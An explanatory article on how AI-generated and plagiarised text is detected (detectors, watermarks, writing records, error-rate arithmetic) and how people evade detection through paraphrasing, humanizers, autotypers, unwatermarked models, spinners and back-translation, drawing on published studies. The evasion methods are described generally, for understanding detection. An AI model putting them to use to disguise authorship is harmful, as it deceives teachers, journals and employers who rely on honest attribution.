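# How People Adapt to Make AI Assistance Harder to Detect

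## What AI detectors, watermarks and writing records can show

AI detection is the attempt to establish, after the fact, whether a person used an AI system to produce a piece of writing. These systems are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Universities want to know because they grade essays as evidence of what a student can do. Journals want to know who wrote the reviews they rely on, and employers want to know who wrote the applications they receive. Since August 2026 the European Union has also required AI companies to make their systems' output recognisable by machine. Some people under scrutiny reword the chatbot's text, switch to another tool, produce a misleading trail of drafts or deny using AI. Some who used no AI also change the way they write.

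Evidence of AI use can come from the text itself, a watermark that the AI company adds, or a record of the writing process. These sources differ mainly in whose help the checker needs.

### Where the evidence comes from

The oldest method is text matching, in which software searches a submission for word sequences that also appear in stored documents. Turnitin, whose software many universities run on student essays, became known for this method. The software needs a large archive but no help from the writer, and a teacher can easily verify a match by comparing the two passages. Chatbot text mostly goes undetected without any effort by the user, because its sentences are new and the archive usually holds no source to find.

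An AI detector is software that estimates from a text alone whether an AI model wrote it. Some detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. AI text tends to score low because chatbots tend to choose probable words. Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested both kinds on academic peer reviews. Fast-DetectGPT, the best tool not trained on such collections, caught 70% of the reviews written entirely by AI. Two commercial classifiers, Pangram and GPTZero, caught 98.3% and 95.8%.

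Detectors are the easiest method to adopt because they require nothing from the writer or the AI company. But a University of Kentucky guide for instructors notes that detectors, unlike similarity checkers, have no source text to compare an essay with. It describes a detector's score as an estimate that nobody can verify independently of the software's own statistics. The guide also warns that plain, predictable phrasing can set off a detector, and that some genres, such as definitions and accounts of standard methods, require such phrasing.

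An AI system adds a text watermark as it chooses words. At most points in a sentence, several next words are acceptable. A secret key splits them into two groups and the system favours one group, as Stan (2026) explains in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. The pattern can't be detected from one word, but a detector with the key can find it over 500 or 1,000 words. Checking for a watermark therefore depends on the AI company both adding it and letting somebody look for it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) commits signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. It also lets them restrict the checking tool, for now, to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and universities, because results on plain text can mislead. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the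 code, according to the European Commission (2026).

Even a correctly read watermark supports only a modest claim. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says marked content "may have been processed by Claude", Stan reports. Someone who quotes a paragraph of Claude's output copies the mark into a document that is otherwise their own, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) describes. The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence. The text may be too short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other material, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes. It may also come from another company's model, which may use a different watermark key or none.

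Content credentials do a related job for files. The tool that makes or edits a file attaches signed metadata describing what it did, in a format that the industry coalition C2PA maintains. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity. A valid signature shows who made the statement about the file, but readers still have to decide whether to believe the signer. This can work well for photographs and recordings if every program that handles the file keeps the metadata. It doesn't work for a paragraph pasted into an essay because, as the EU code acknowledges, free-form text cannot carry metadata.

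The same code allows companies to log what their systems write and check texts against the log later. This would be text matching against an archive that contains the systems' own output. Logging is optional, though, and the code gives users control over what a company logs and how long it keeps it.

A process record is evidence of how a document was written, such as its version history or a log of keystrokes. Turnitin sells a tool called Clarity, introduced in July 2025, that tracks a student's writing activity through an assignment (IT Brief UK, *Turnitin flags AI surge as students seek feedback, not fakes*, 2026). The writer has to work in software that keeps the record, but the AI company doesn't have to do anything. Such a record can show that an essay was typed and revised over several evenings, or that it was pasted in all at once. It cannot show where the typed sentences came from.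 The University of Kentucky concludes in its guide that only direct observation can verify whether someone used AI during an assessment, but concedes that watching people write may not suit the assessment's purpose.

### Error rates, and how often a flag is right

A detector's true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know the chance that the flag is right, which depends on both rates and on the share of the essays that AI wrote.

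Take 1,000 essays, 150 of them AI-written, and a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 135 of the 150 AI essays and misses 15. Of the 850 human essays it flags 1%, or about 8.5. That makes 143.5 flags, of which 135 are right, or about 94%. In general, if p is the share of AI-written essays, the proportion of correct flags is

(true positive rate × p) ÷ (true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)).

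The 15% in the example is realistic. Turnitin (2026) reported that since October 2025 about 15% of submitted essays had contained more than 80% AI-generated writing, up from an average of 3% when it launched its first detector in April 2023. These figures come from two different versions of the company's own detector, so part of the rise may reflect better detection. At 3%, the detector in the example would flag 27 AI essays and 9.7 human ones, so only about 74% of its flags would be correct. A flag is therefore weaker evidence in a class where few people use AI.

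Both rates depend on the threshold used. Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. A higher threshold flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, which covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the very low false positive rates that a disciplinary process needs. The false positive rate can also be higher than average for some people, such as those writing in a second language, who are the focus of HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026).

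### Assistance and generation

Many essays don't fit the arithmetic above, which assumes that each one is either AI-written or human-written. Students who use AI might ask a chatbot for ideas and write every sentence themselves, write in Spanish and have the chatbot translate, have it fix their commas, or give it the assignment and submit what comes back. Saha and colleagues cite usage data showing that nearly two-thirds of writing-related ChatGPT conversations involve changing text the user supplied, so the last of these uses may not be the typical one.

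For their own study, the researchers built reviews at five levels of AI involvement, starting from human reviews written in 2017 or earlier. The first level was the human review, unchanged. At the second, a model polished the human review for grammar and flow. At the third, a model expanded a human's main points into a full review, turning about 163 words into 679. At the last two, a model wrote the review from the paper and the conference's guidelines, with or without extra advice on good reviewing. The researchers counted the expanded reviews as violations of a rule that allows only polishing, though they said "mixed" describes them best.

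Several conferences and publishers have such a rule, but commercial detectors made more errors on the polished reviews than on the untouched ones. Pangram classified 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI, up from none of the untouched ones, and GPTZero classified 3.4%, up from 1%. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had used AI only for polishing, a 3% error rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations. A total ban on AI would not solve the problem, because polished reviews would then be violations and the detectors would miss most of them.

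Older detectors did far worse. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five language models polish 300 human texts to varying degrees and ran the resulting 14,700 samples through twelve detectors. After the lightest polishing by GPT-4o, individual detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts. Some detectors flagged lightly and heavily polished texts at similar rates. One flagged 47.69% of texts with minor edits and 51.98% with major ones. Fast-DetectGPT flagged slightly fewer texts when a model had changed 75% of the words than when it had changed 1%.

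Newer tools try to measure the degree of AI editing. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and separates how much of the text AI edited (scope) from how heavily it did so (intensity). Multiplying the two gives an overall magnitude, but very different texts can have the same magnitude. If AI lightly retouched 80% of an essay, at an intensity of 0.25, the magnitude is 0.2, the same as for an essay with one fifth entirely rewritten. Many teachers would allow the first and punish the second. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific papers, has a separate class for AI-polished writing. In tests on peer reviews, it classified at most 3% of AI-polished reviews and 90% to 100% of AI-written reviews as AI-generated. Its performance on polished text is roughly level with Pangram's. Its public demo counts polished text as human and reports only generated text as AI, a sensible policy decision that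 users could easily overlook.

The difficulty may come partly from editing itself. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) distinguishes models that write a whole text, which leave a recognisable style, from models that edit someone else's, which do not leave one consistent style.

Turnitin's scores can also misstate how much of an essay AI wrote. *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a test by Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University, who ran 81 sample essays through the software. The essays ranged from entirely human-written to entirely generated by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays. Its score was often too high for essays with 15% to 40% AI-generated words and consistently too low for those with 70% to 100%. A university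 that based the size of its penalties on these scores could therefore punish light users too harshly and heavy users too leniently.

Turnitin replied that papers with more AI writing did receive higher scores, that the sample was small and artificially mixed, and that the company accepts missing some AI text in order to keep false positives under 1%. The sample was small, which also means it could not confirm a false positive rate that low. Even if all 81 essays had been human and none had been flagged, the true rate could still be nearly 4%. Atamhenwan, who also runs an AI company, advises treating a score above 60% as one indicator among several.

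Watermarks also blur the line between AI editing and AI writing. The Commission's guidelines exempt translations and standard editing from the marking duty, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, but Claude's watermark works inside the model and can appear in a proofread email as well as a full draft. Anthropic says the mark is sparser in proofreading, where the model has few words to choose. A proofread text is therefore less likely to be mistaken for an AI draft, but a freer rewrite carries more of the mark. None of these tools helps much with a rule against taking ideas from AI, because a student who borrows an argument and words it alone produces human text, with no watermark and a genuine record of the writing process.

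### Four ways of adapting

People who want to hide AI use, or avoid suspicion of it, can edit the text by hand or run it through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human. If an institution asks for records of the writing process, they can imitate that process, for example with an autotyper, software that enters finished text into a document gradually, as if a person were typing it.

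People can also switch to a tool that leaves no watermark. Watermarking varies by company and place. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that Anthropic applies its watermark wherever it offers Claude, while OpenAI marks ChatGPT text in the EU and lets developers who use its models through its programming interface choose whether to add a mark. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its developer's control, need not carry a watermark.

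Finally, writers can misreport their use of AI. Many rules about AI depend on the writer's declaration, and a false one is easy to make. When neither the text nor the writing record shows signs of AI use, that declaration may be the only evidence available.

Some people do these things to hide cheating, but others have broken no rule. A student who wrote every word may rephrase a paragraph because a detector flagged it, and Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* describes a survey whose recommendations include protecting students from wrongful accusations. Others object to being checked. A keystroke log records far more about a person than the finished essay does, and the University of Kentucky's guide notes that detector companies may store the work teachers upload and use it to improve their products.

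## Copied text, synonym swapping and paid essays before 2023

Universities were checking essays with software such as Turnitin, which dates from 1999, long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In its early years, Turnitin was used to catch people who copied from websites, articles and one another, and some of them learned to disguise what they had copied.

### How matching works

*Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues, 2020) reports that Turnitin compares each submission with current and old versions of web pages, published articles and every assignment ever submitted to the system. Several competitors query an ordinary search engine instead. Turnitin shows staff a percentage, which Leeds Beckett University's *View Turnitin submissions and similarity reports* defines as the share of the text that resembles other sources in the database.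 Properly quoted passages can raise this percentage, so someone has to read the matches before calling them plagiarism.

The companies don't publish their exact rules, but a simplified version shows why small changes matter. Suppose the software looks for runs of five consecutive words that match a source. A copied sentence of 20 words contains 16 such runs. Changing the tenth word breaks five of them and leaves 11, so the software still finds the source. Changing every fifth word breaks all 16, although four-fifths of the words are still copied.

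The software also can't match text that isn't in its collection. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021) submitted unaltered copied passages to Turnitin. It matched 98.7% of the text copied from Wikipedia but 5.4% of the text copied from graduation theses at a Czech university, apparently because it held few of those theses.

### Rewording and translating

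Foltýnek and colleagues tested how well different ways of disguising copied text worked. They ran documents in eight languages through 15 matching systems and scored each result from 0 (one sentence found, or less) to 5 (nearly everything found). Turnitin scored 4.9 on text pasted from Wikipedia, 4.2 after the researchers swapped in synonyms by hand, and 2.0 after they paraphrased it. The best system, Urkund, scored 5.0, 4.6 and 2.7. Swapping synonyms by hand did little to hide copying from the better systems. Paraphrasing hid much more, but it takes much of the effort that copying is supposed to save.

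Almost all of the 15 systems failed to detect translated text. Fourteen scored 0.5 or less, often matching only the list of references. The other, Akademia, scored 1.1. It compares meanings as well as words, but its database was much smaller than its competitors'.

Students could also translate a passage into another language and back, which changed the wording. *Back translation* (Jones and Sheridan, 2015) presented this as a new and "less-detectable" form of plagiarism. Software makers have since advertised remedies. A sponsored article, *How StrikePlagiarism.com reveals translated plagiarism* (2025), promotes one company's translation matching, but that company's product scored 0.4 on translated text in the 2020 test.

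### Text spinners

A text spinner is software that swaps words for synonyms so that copied text no longer matches its source. Website owners were the first to use spinners, to republish articles without search engines recognising the duplicates. In *Using Internet based paraphrasing tools*, Rogerson and McCarthy (2017) describe discovering such tools at an Australian university. A student had submitted an assignment on employee performance reviews that referred to "worker execution audits", a phrase the student could not explain. After another student later mentioned paraphrasing websites, the two lecturers typed "employee performance reviews" into one, and it returned "representative execution surveys".

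They then ran a paragraph of their own published work through two free rewriting tools. Turnitin had matched the original completely, but it matched 0% of either rewritten version, even though one kept 77 of the original's 153 words.

That example was a single paragraph. Wahle and colleagues ran a larger test with two commercial spinners, here called A and B. On average, B replaced about one word in eight when used lightly and one in five when used heavily. The table gives the share of copied Wikipedia text that two text-matching systems still reported.

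| Version of the text | Turnitin | PlagScan |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.7% | 65.0% |
| Spinner B, light | 74.5% | 19.1% |
| Spinner B, heavy | 50.1% | 3.1% |
| Spinner A | 30.2% | 0.5% |

Even 30% would probably make a teacher look more closely. But the researchers point out that a student who spins only a few paragraphs of a longer essay will often stay below the software's alert threshold.

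They proposed looking for signs of the spinner instead of searching for the source. They trained language models to tell original paragraphs from spun ones, with spun text only from spinner A. On a scale that works roughly like the percentage of correct answers, the best model scored 99.7 on new text from spinner A but 71.6 on text from spinner B, which was not in its training data. Experienced readers did no better on spinner B. When 32 people from the academic integrity field were warned that some excerpts were machine-paraphrased, they judged its text correctly 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

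The two kinds of checking complemented each other. Heavier spinning hid more copied text from Turnitin but made the spinner's patterns easier for the trained models to recognise, so no amount of spinning was best for evading both. However, a checker would need new training examples for every popular spinner, and most spinners charge for their output.

### Tortured phrases

Spinners replaced technical terms that have no synonyms, a mistake any specialist could spot. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) collected examples from published research papers. "Artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness", "signal to noise" became "flag to clamor", and "random forest", a standard statistical method, became "irregular timberland". One paper on logistics named FedEx and "Uninterruptible Power Supply" as leading delivery companies, where the source must have meant UPS.

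The researchers found the first phrases by chance and then used them to find more. In May 2021 they searched Dimensions, a database of scholarly literature, for 30 of the phrases. The Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP* reported that the search returned 860 articles, 31 of them in Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the most of any journal. When the researchers entered the correct terms into a free online spinner, it produced the same odd phrases. This is good evidence that such software produced the phrases, though it doesn't show who ran it. The researchers suspected that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce articles for sale, had written some of the papers.

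Cabanac and colleagues also estimated that the journal had accepted about 500 questionable articles. This estimate is less direct and rests mainly on 389 papers accepted within 30 days of submission, plus others awaiting publication. They ran the 389 abstracts through a detector built to recognise GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and 81% scored above 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% of some 139,000 other Elsevier abstracts. But translation also raised scores. None of 50 abstracts from respected mathematics journals scored above 0.9 until the researchers translated them into Chinese and back, after which a fifth did. A high score could therefore mean that the text was generated or that the author had used a translation program.

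Counting phrases proved more reliable, and Cabanac turned the method into a public tool, the Problematic Paper Screener. Its list grew from 276 phrases in October 2021 to more than 7,000, as Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues report in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. A single phrase can be legitimate ("enormous information" sometimes means just that), so the count depends on how many phrases a paper must contain to be flagged. With a minimum of two, at least 98% of flagged papers prove on a second look to be plagiarism, according to CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre. With that threshold, the screener found 416 papers from 2018, 638 from 2019, 1,135 from 2020 and more than 1,500 from 2021. The 2021 figure is fewer than three in every 10,000 articles published that year, but it is a minimum, since an author who proofread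 the spun text would have removed the phrases.

The phrases stay in print, so a disguise that got past peer review can still be detected years later. Cabanac says in *Problematic Paper Screener* that the tool has helped bring about more than 1,000 retractions. Retraction Watch's *'Cerebral torment'* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers in October 2026 for such phrases, including "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" (presumably smart grids and smart homes).

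### Paid essays

A student with money could instead pay somebody to write the essay. Sellers advertised their work as "plagiarism-free", and it often passed matching software because the writer had composed new sentences.

It is hard to establish how many students paid for essays. A 2018 review pooled 71 survey samples from 1978 to 2016, covering 54,514 students, of whom 3.5% admitted paying for work. In the samples from 2014 onwards, the figure was 15.7%. These data don't show that the rise was a response to matching software. Students were also admitting to more cheating of other kinds, and more of the recent surveys came from outside North America, where paying may always have been more common. Most samples consisted of volunteers, the median response rate was 17% where the review could calculate it, and students were reported to have been promised anonymity in fewer than half of the samples.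 Students who had bought essays had good reason not to answer, so the true figures are probably higher.

Software makers responded with authorship comparison, which measures features of an essay such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation, and compares them with the same student's earlier work. The software may also examine the file's stored details, which can include the name of the account that created it. Leeds Beckett's guide lists a Turnitin function for viewing those details. These checks can give a teacher a reason to ask questions, but the comparison needs earlier work that the student really wrote. A student who has used the same ghostwriter since the first term will look consistent. Honest students' writing also changes as they learn or get help from a tutor, so a mismatch in style is much harder to defend as evidence at a hearing than two identical paragraphs.

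Some companies that checked essays for plagiarism also offered services that could help students cheat. Foltýnek and colleagues found that one free plagiarism checker also offered a paraphrasing tool. The owner of another checker, Viper, seemed to them to be an essay mill, a business that sells essays to students. Viper's 2016 terms said that it would add essays to a database for other students nine months after checking them. The company later removed the clause and told the researchers that it used no essay without the author's explicit consent.

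### Plain copying persists

Plain copying has continued despite all these ways around matching software. Turnitin's *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* (2026) reports that 6.16% of submissions since April 2023 have matched existing text by more than 80%, compared with 6.86% between November 2019 and November 2022. Turnitin calls the share consistent and treats it as "traditional" plagiarism.

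Of the recent high-scoring papers, 91% mainly matched other students' papers and 7.8% mainly matched the internet. Some of those students surely copied from a friend or an older essay, but a paper can also match because its author submitted it twice or because a whole class filled in the same template. The release doesn't separate these cases.

Papers that mainly matched web sources did become less common, falling by about a third, from about 0.74% of all submissions in the earlier period (10.75% of 6.86%) to 0.48% in the later one. Some students who once pasted from websites may now ask a chatbot, but changes in which schools use Turnitin, or in the kinds of work they submit, could produce the same drop.

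Free spinners have been online since at least 2011, and anyone who can write can reword a sentence, yet about one submission in 16 still arrives with most of its text already in the archive. Some of these students may not know that the software exists, may not expect anyone to read the report, or may be too short of time to care. A detection method can therefore keep catching people long after its weakness is public. Its statistics are little help in studying people who have learned to avoid it, because a successfully disguised essay gets a low score, as most essays do.

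### Original text on demand

Language models removed the awkward wording that had given spinners away. A spinner replaced "forest" with "timberland" because it handled words one by one, while a large language model can rewrite a whole sentence and leave the technical term alone. *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2022) compares text rewritten by a spinner with text rewritten by GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. On a scale where guessing scores about 50, human readers scored between 79 and 85 at recognising the spinner's text and between 51 and 56 at recognising GPT-3's. PlagScan, the matching system in the test, scored between 49 and 57 on both. Today's humanizers do the same job as spinners, using these better models.

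Most chatbot users had no need to rewrite a source. They could get an original essay on the set question, which until then had meant hiring a person. One group of 96 online ghostwriters charged an average of about $32 per 1,000 words, less than traditional essay mills. ChatGPT was free at first and answered in seconds, at any hour, with no seller who might later expose the buyer. Matching software had no earlier document to compare with the essay, so its makers began to look in the wording for signs that a machine had produced it.

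## The first AI detectors and the case that rewriting would defeat them, 2023

By the end of January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, a teacher could paste an essay into any of several websites that would judge whether a machine had written it. Some sites used trained classifiers, and others used zero-shot tests, which rely on measures such as perplexity. Researchers soon began rewriting AI text to see whether the detectors would still recognise it, and by April they were arguing over whether detection could work at all.

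### How the first detectors worked

To build a classifier, developers collect many texts whose origin they know and label each one as human or AI. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), its developers split human-written texts into prompts and responses, then had a range of language models answer the same prompts. Because the human and AI texts covered the same topics, the classifier could not tell them apart by subject matter. The developers then adjusted an existing language model, example by example, until it mostly gave AI texts higher scores than human ones. To check a new essay, the website runs it through this model and turns the score into a verdict.

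A classifier learns from examples which features to use, and it gives a score without reasons. Its accuracy also depends on those examples. OpenAI warned that its classifier was sometimes "extremely confident in a wrong prediction" when a text was very different from the ones in its training data.

A zero-shot test needs a language model but no labelled essays. The software goes through the essay one token at a time and records the probability that the model gave to each token, based on the text before it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the average of these probabilities (a geometric mean, so one very unlikely word counts for a lot). If the model gave every token a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5. AI text tends to have low perplexity. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured a mean perplexity of about 5 for passages from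 one model. After another model had rewritten the passages five times, the mean was 8.7 or 10.5, depending on which model did the rewriting.

Perplexity alone can't distinguish a chatbot from a person who writes predictably. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes slightly altered copies of a text and uses a language model to calculate how probable the original and each copy are. Changes usually make a chatbot's text less probable, because the chatbot had already chosen highly probable words. Changes to a human text don't lower the probability as consistently. The method works best with the model that wrote the text, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT's models private.

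### OpenAI's classifier, January to July 2023

OpenAI released its classifier on 31 January 2023, after weeks of discussion in schools and colleges about ChatGPT and cheating. Jan Leike, who led the company's safety work, warned that the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes" (Fortune, 2023).

OpenAI reported that its classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. For 1,000 essays, 150 of them AI-written, those rates would produce 39 correct flags and about 77 false ones, so about a third of the flags would be right. Ordinary essays may have been easier to classify than the challenge set, but OpenAI told users not to make the tool their main basis for a decision. It also called the classifier very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and recommended it only for English.

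The company wrote that users could edit AI text to evade the classifier and that developers could retrain it on edits that had worked, but that it was "unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term."

On 20 July, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI withdrew the tool because of its "low rate of accuracy". It announced this in an update to the original post, "with little fanfare" according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*, and said it was researching better provenance techniques for text. An OpenAI help page for teachers says that a detector the company had tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, possibly because famous texts appear many times in training data and models can predict them closely. The page also mentions signs that such a tool could disadvantage students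 who had learned English as a second language or whose writing was formulaic or concise, and says that students can evade detection with small edits.

### Tests on edited and rewritten text

Nine researchers tested that last point in the spring of 2023. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, describe how each of them prepared six documents. One was the researcher's own writing in English, and one was human writing machine-translated into English. Two came straight from ChatGPT. The fifth was ChatGPT text that the researcher edited by hand, exchanging some words and reordering parts of sentences, and the sixth was ChatGPT text rewritten by a paraphrasing program. None of the human texts had been online, so no language model could have trained on them. The team ran all 54 documents through 14 detectors, including Turnitin's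 new one, for 756 tests.

The detectors were right about 96% of the time on English text written by people, averaged over three ways of scoring uncertain verdicts. Accuracy was 74% on untouched ChatGPT text, 42% on hand-edited versions and 26% on machine-paraphrased ones. Turnitin did best. It flagged all 18 untouched ChatGPT texts, at least tentatively, and none of the 18 human ones, but it missed four of the nine hand-edited texts and six of the nine paraphrased ones. OpenAI's classifier also flagged no human text, a better result than its published false positive rate of 9% would suggest, though 18 documents are too few to establish a rate.

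Some tools made one kind of error very rare at the expense of the other. An early version of GPTZero missed only three of the 36 AI texts but flagged half of the human ones as possibly AI-written. Another tool classified every document as human, so it was right about all 18 human texts but caught none of the AI ones. On average, the tools flagged 2.4% of the human texts written in English and 11.1% of the translated ones. One detector advised its users, "You should edit your text until there's less detectable AI content."

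The study used only nine documents of each type and one version of ChatGPT, and its average included many weak tools, so the exact percentages matter less than the steep drop after light effort. The researchers concluded that universities should not use the detectors they had tested.

A larger experiment used only automatic rewriting. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained a paraphrasing model on different English translations of the same foreign novels, which express the same meaning in different words. They had three language models write 300-token passages, rewrote each passage once, and ran both versions through five detectors, each set to flag 1% of human texts. The table shows the share of AI passages that four of the detectors caught before and after the heaviest rewriting. GPT-2 XL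 is an OpenAI model from 2019, and OPT-13B is a larger one from Meta.

| Detector | GPT-2 XL, original | GPT-2 XL, rewritten | OPT-13B, original | OPT-13B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark check | 100% | 57.2% | 99.9% | 52.8% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 1.0% |

Rewriting made DetectGPT miss nearly all of GPT-2 XL's text. But most of the other failures occurred even without rewriting. On passages from GPT-3.5, the most capable model in the study, OpenAI's classifier caught 30.0% of the originals and 15.6% of the rewritten passages, while DetectGPT caught none of the originals. A student in early 2023 who submitted a chatbot's answer unchanged had a good chance of passing a detector set this strictly.

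Rewriting also somewhat reduced quality. Three teachers and editors judged 60 of the rewritten passages and rated 95% of the most lightly reworded ones as equivalent or nearly equivalent to the original, compared with 70% of the most heavily reworded ones. The model sometimes left out content, and with heavy rewording it tended to change invented names, such as the names of moves in a video game.

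Sadasivan and colleagues found that classifiers held up better against rewriting than perplexity-style tests did. One round of rewriting by a small model cut DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598, close to chance. An older OpenAI classifier, built to detect GPT-2, went from catching 100% of GPT-2 passages to about 92%, at a false positive rate of 1%. That fell to 80% when the researchers could check ten rewritten versions of each passage against the detector and keep the one with the lowest score. A detector that anyone can use is therefore easier to evade than one open only to teachers.

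### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that the problem extended beyond the detectors of the day. They proved an upper limit on the AUROC of any detector that uses only the text. The limit depends on how far apart human and AI writing are, as measured by total variation distance (TV).

Suppose 60% of AI essays and 40% of human essays have no spelling mistakes. The gap for this set of essays is 20 percentage points, or 0.2. TV is the largest gap that any set of texts could give. It is 0 if people and the AI produce every possible text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

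A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set, namely the texts that it flags. The gap between its true positive rate and its false positive rate is the gap for that set, so it can't be larger than TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC can also be read as an area. Draw a square with sides of length 1, put the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side, and plot a point for every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under the resulting curve. The inequality keeps the curve on or below a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and rises at 45 degrees until it meets the top. The part of the square above that line is a triangle whose two short sides are each 1 − TV long, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Removing the triangle from the square leaves the limit:

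AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, the triangle has an area of 0.8²/2 = 0.32, and no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. With TV = 0.5, the area is 0.125 and the upper limit on AUROC is 0.875.

The first inequality also limits the share of AI texts a detector can catch at any given false positive rate. At TV = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 51% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues calculated that catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

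The theorem is sound, but using it as a forecast requires assuming that better language models write more like people, so that TV shrinks. The researchers offered two pieces of evidence for this assumption. First, larger neural networks came closer to imitating an artificial language whose probabilities were known exactly. Second, the estimated TV between web text and the output of the four GPT-2 models fell as the models grew. Nobody can measure TV directly on whole texts, so for the second result the researchers sorted the entire vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which discards nearly everything a reader would call style.

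The same inequality also gives a lower bound on TV, because no detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. In Saha and colleagues' 2026 tests, Pangram caught nearly all the fully AI-written peer reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones, so TV for that kind of text was probably close to 1 three years after the forecast, even though models had become much stronger. A likely reason is that companies train chatbots to give answers that users rate highly as well as to imitate people, which produces a style that few people share. However, none of those reviews had been disguised, and the theorem allows for someone deliberately reducing TV.

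### More text, better odds

Within weeks, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), from the same computer science department at the University of Maryland, replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accepted the inequality but objected that it applies only when the checker has a single sample. With several samples from the same source, small differences add up.

Suppose a chatbot uses some feature, such as a subordinate clause, in 60% of its sentences and people use it in 50% of theirs. For one sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and a detector that looks for this feature has an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Over 100 sentences, the chatbot will use the feature about 60 times and a person about 50 times, with each count typically varying by about 5, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. Over 400 sentences, the expected counts are 240 and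 200, each varying by about 10, and the AUROC is above 0.99.

Chakraborty and colleagues proved more generally that if the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human writing is above 0, the best possible detector can get as close to perfect as desired with enough samples. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so if a new model halves that distance, a detector needs four times as much text.

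Their experiments supported this. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. Existing detectors improved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 as passages got longer. Rewriting lowered detection performance by roughly 15%, but longer passages were still easier to detect than shorter ones. An estimate for the best possible detector rose from 0.58 to 0.97 when the researchers compared six-word sequences instead of single words. That figure is weaker evidence, because they had only 500 passages of each kind. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection that small, so even two sets of human writing would look different.

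### What the two theorems predict about users

Neither theorem describes what chatbot users do, and both leave out something that matters for a student handing in one essay.

A student's essay has a fixed length. In the example above, a detector set to flag 1% of human writers would catch a little over a third of the chatbot's texts at 100 sentences, about a 2,000-word essay, and about 95% at 400 sentences, the length of a short dissertation. A real detector combines many features and needs less text than this, but a teacher still can't get more text from a finished essay. The reply by Chakraborty and colleagues fits an account that posts every day, their own example, or a company that submits hundreds of articles, but it helps little with a cover letter or a two-sentence survey answer. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field,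 presents the ceiling as too pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of texts, which is true where a checker can get more of them.

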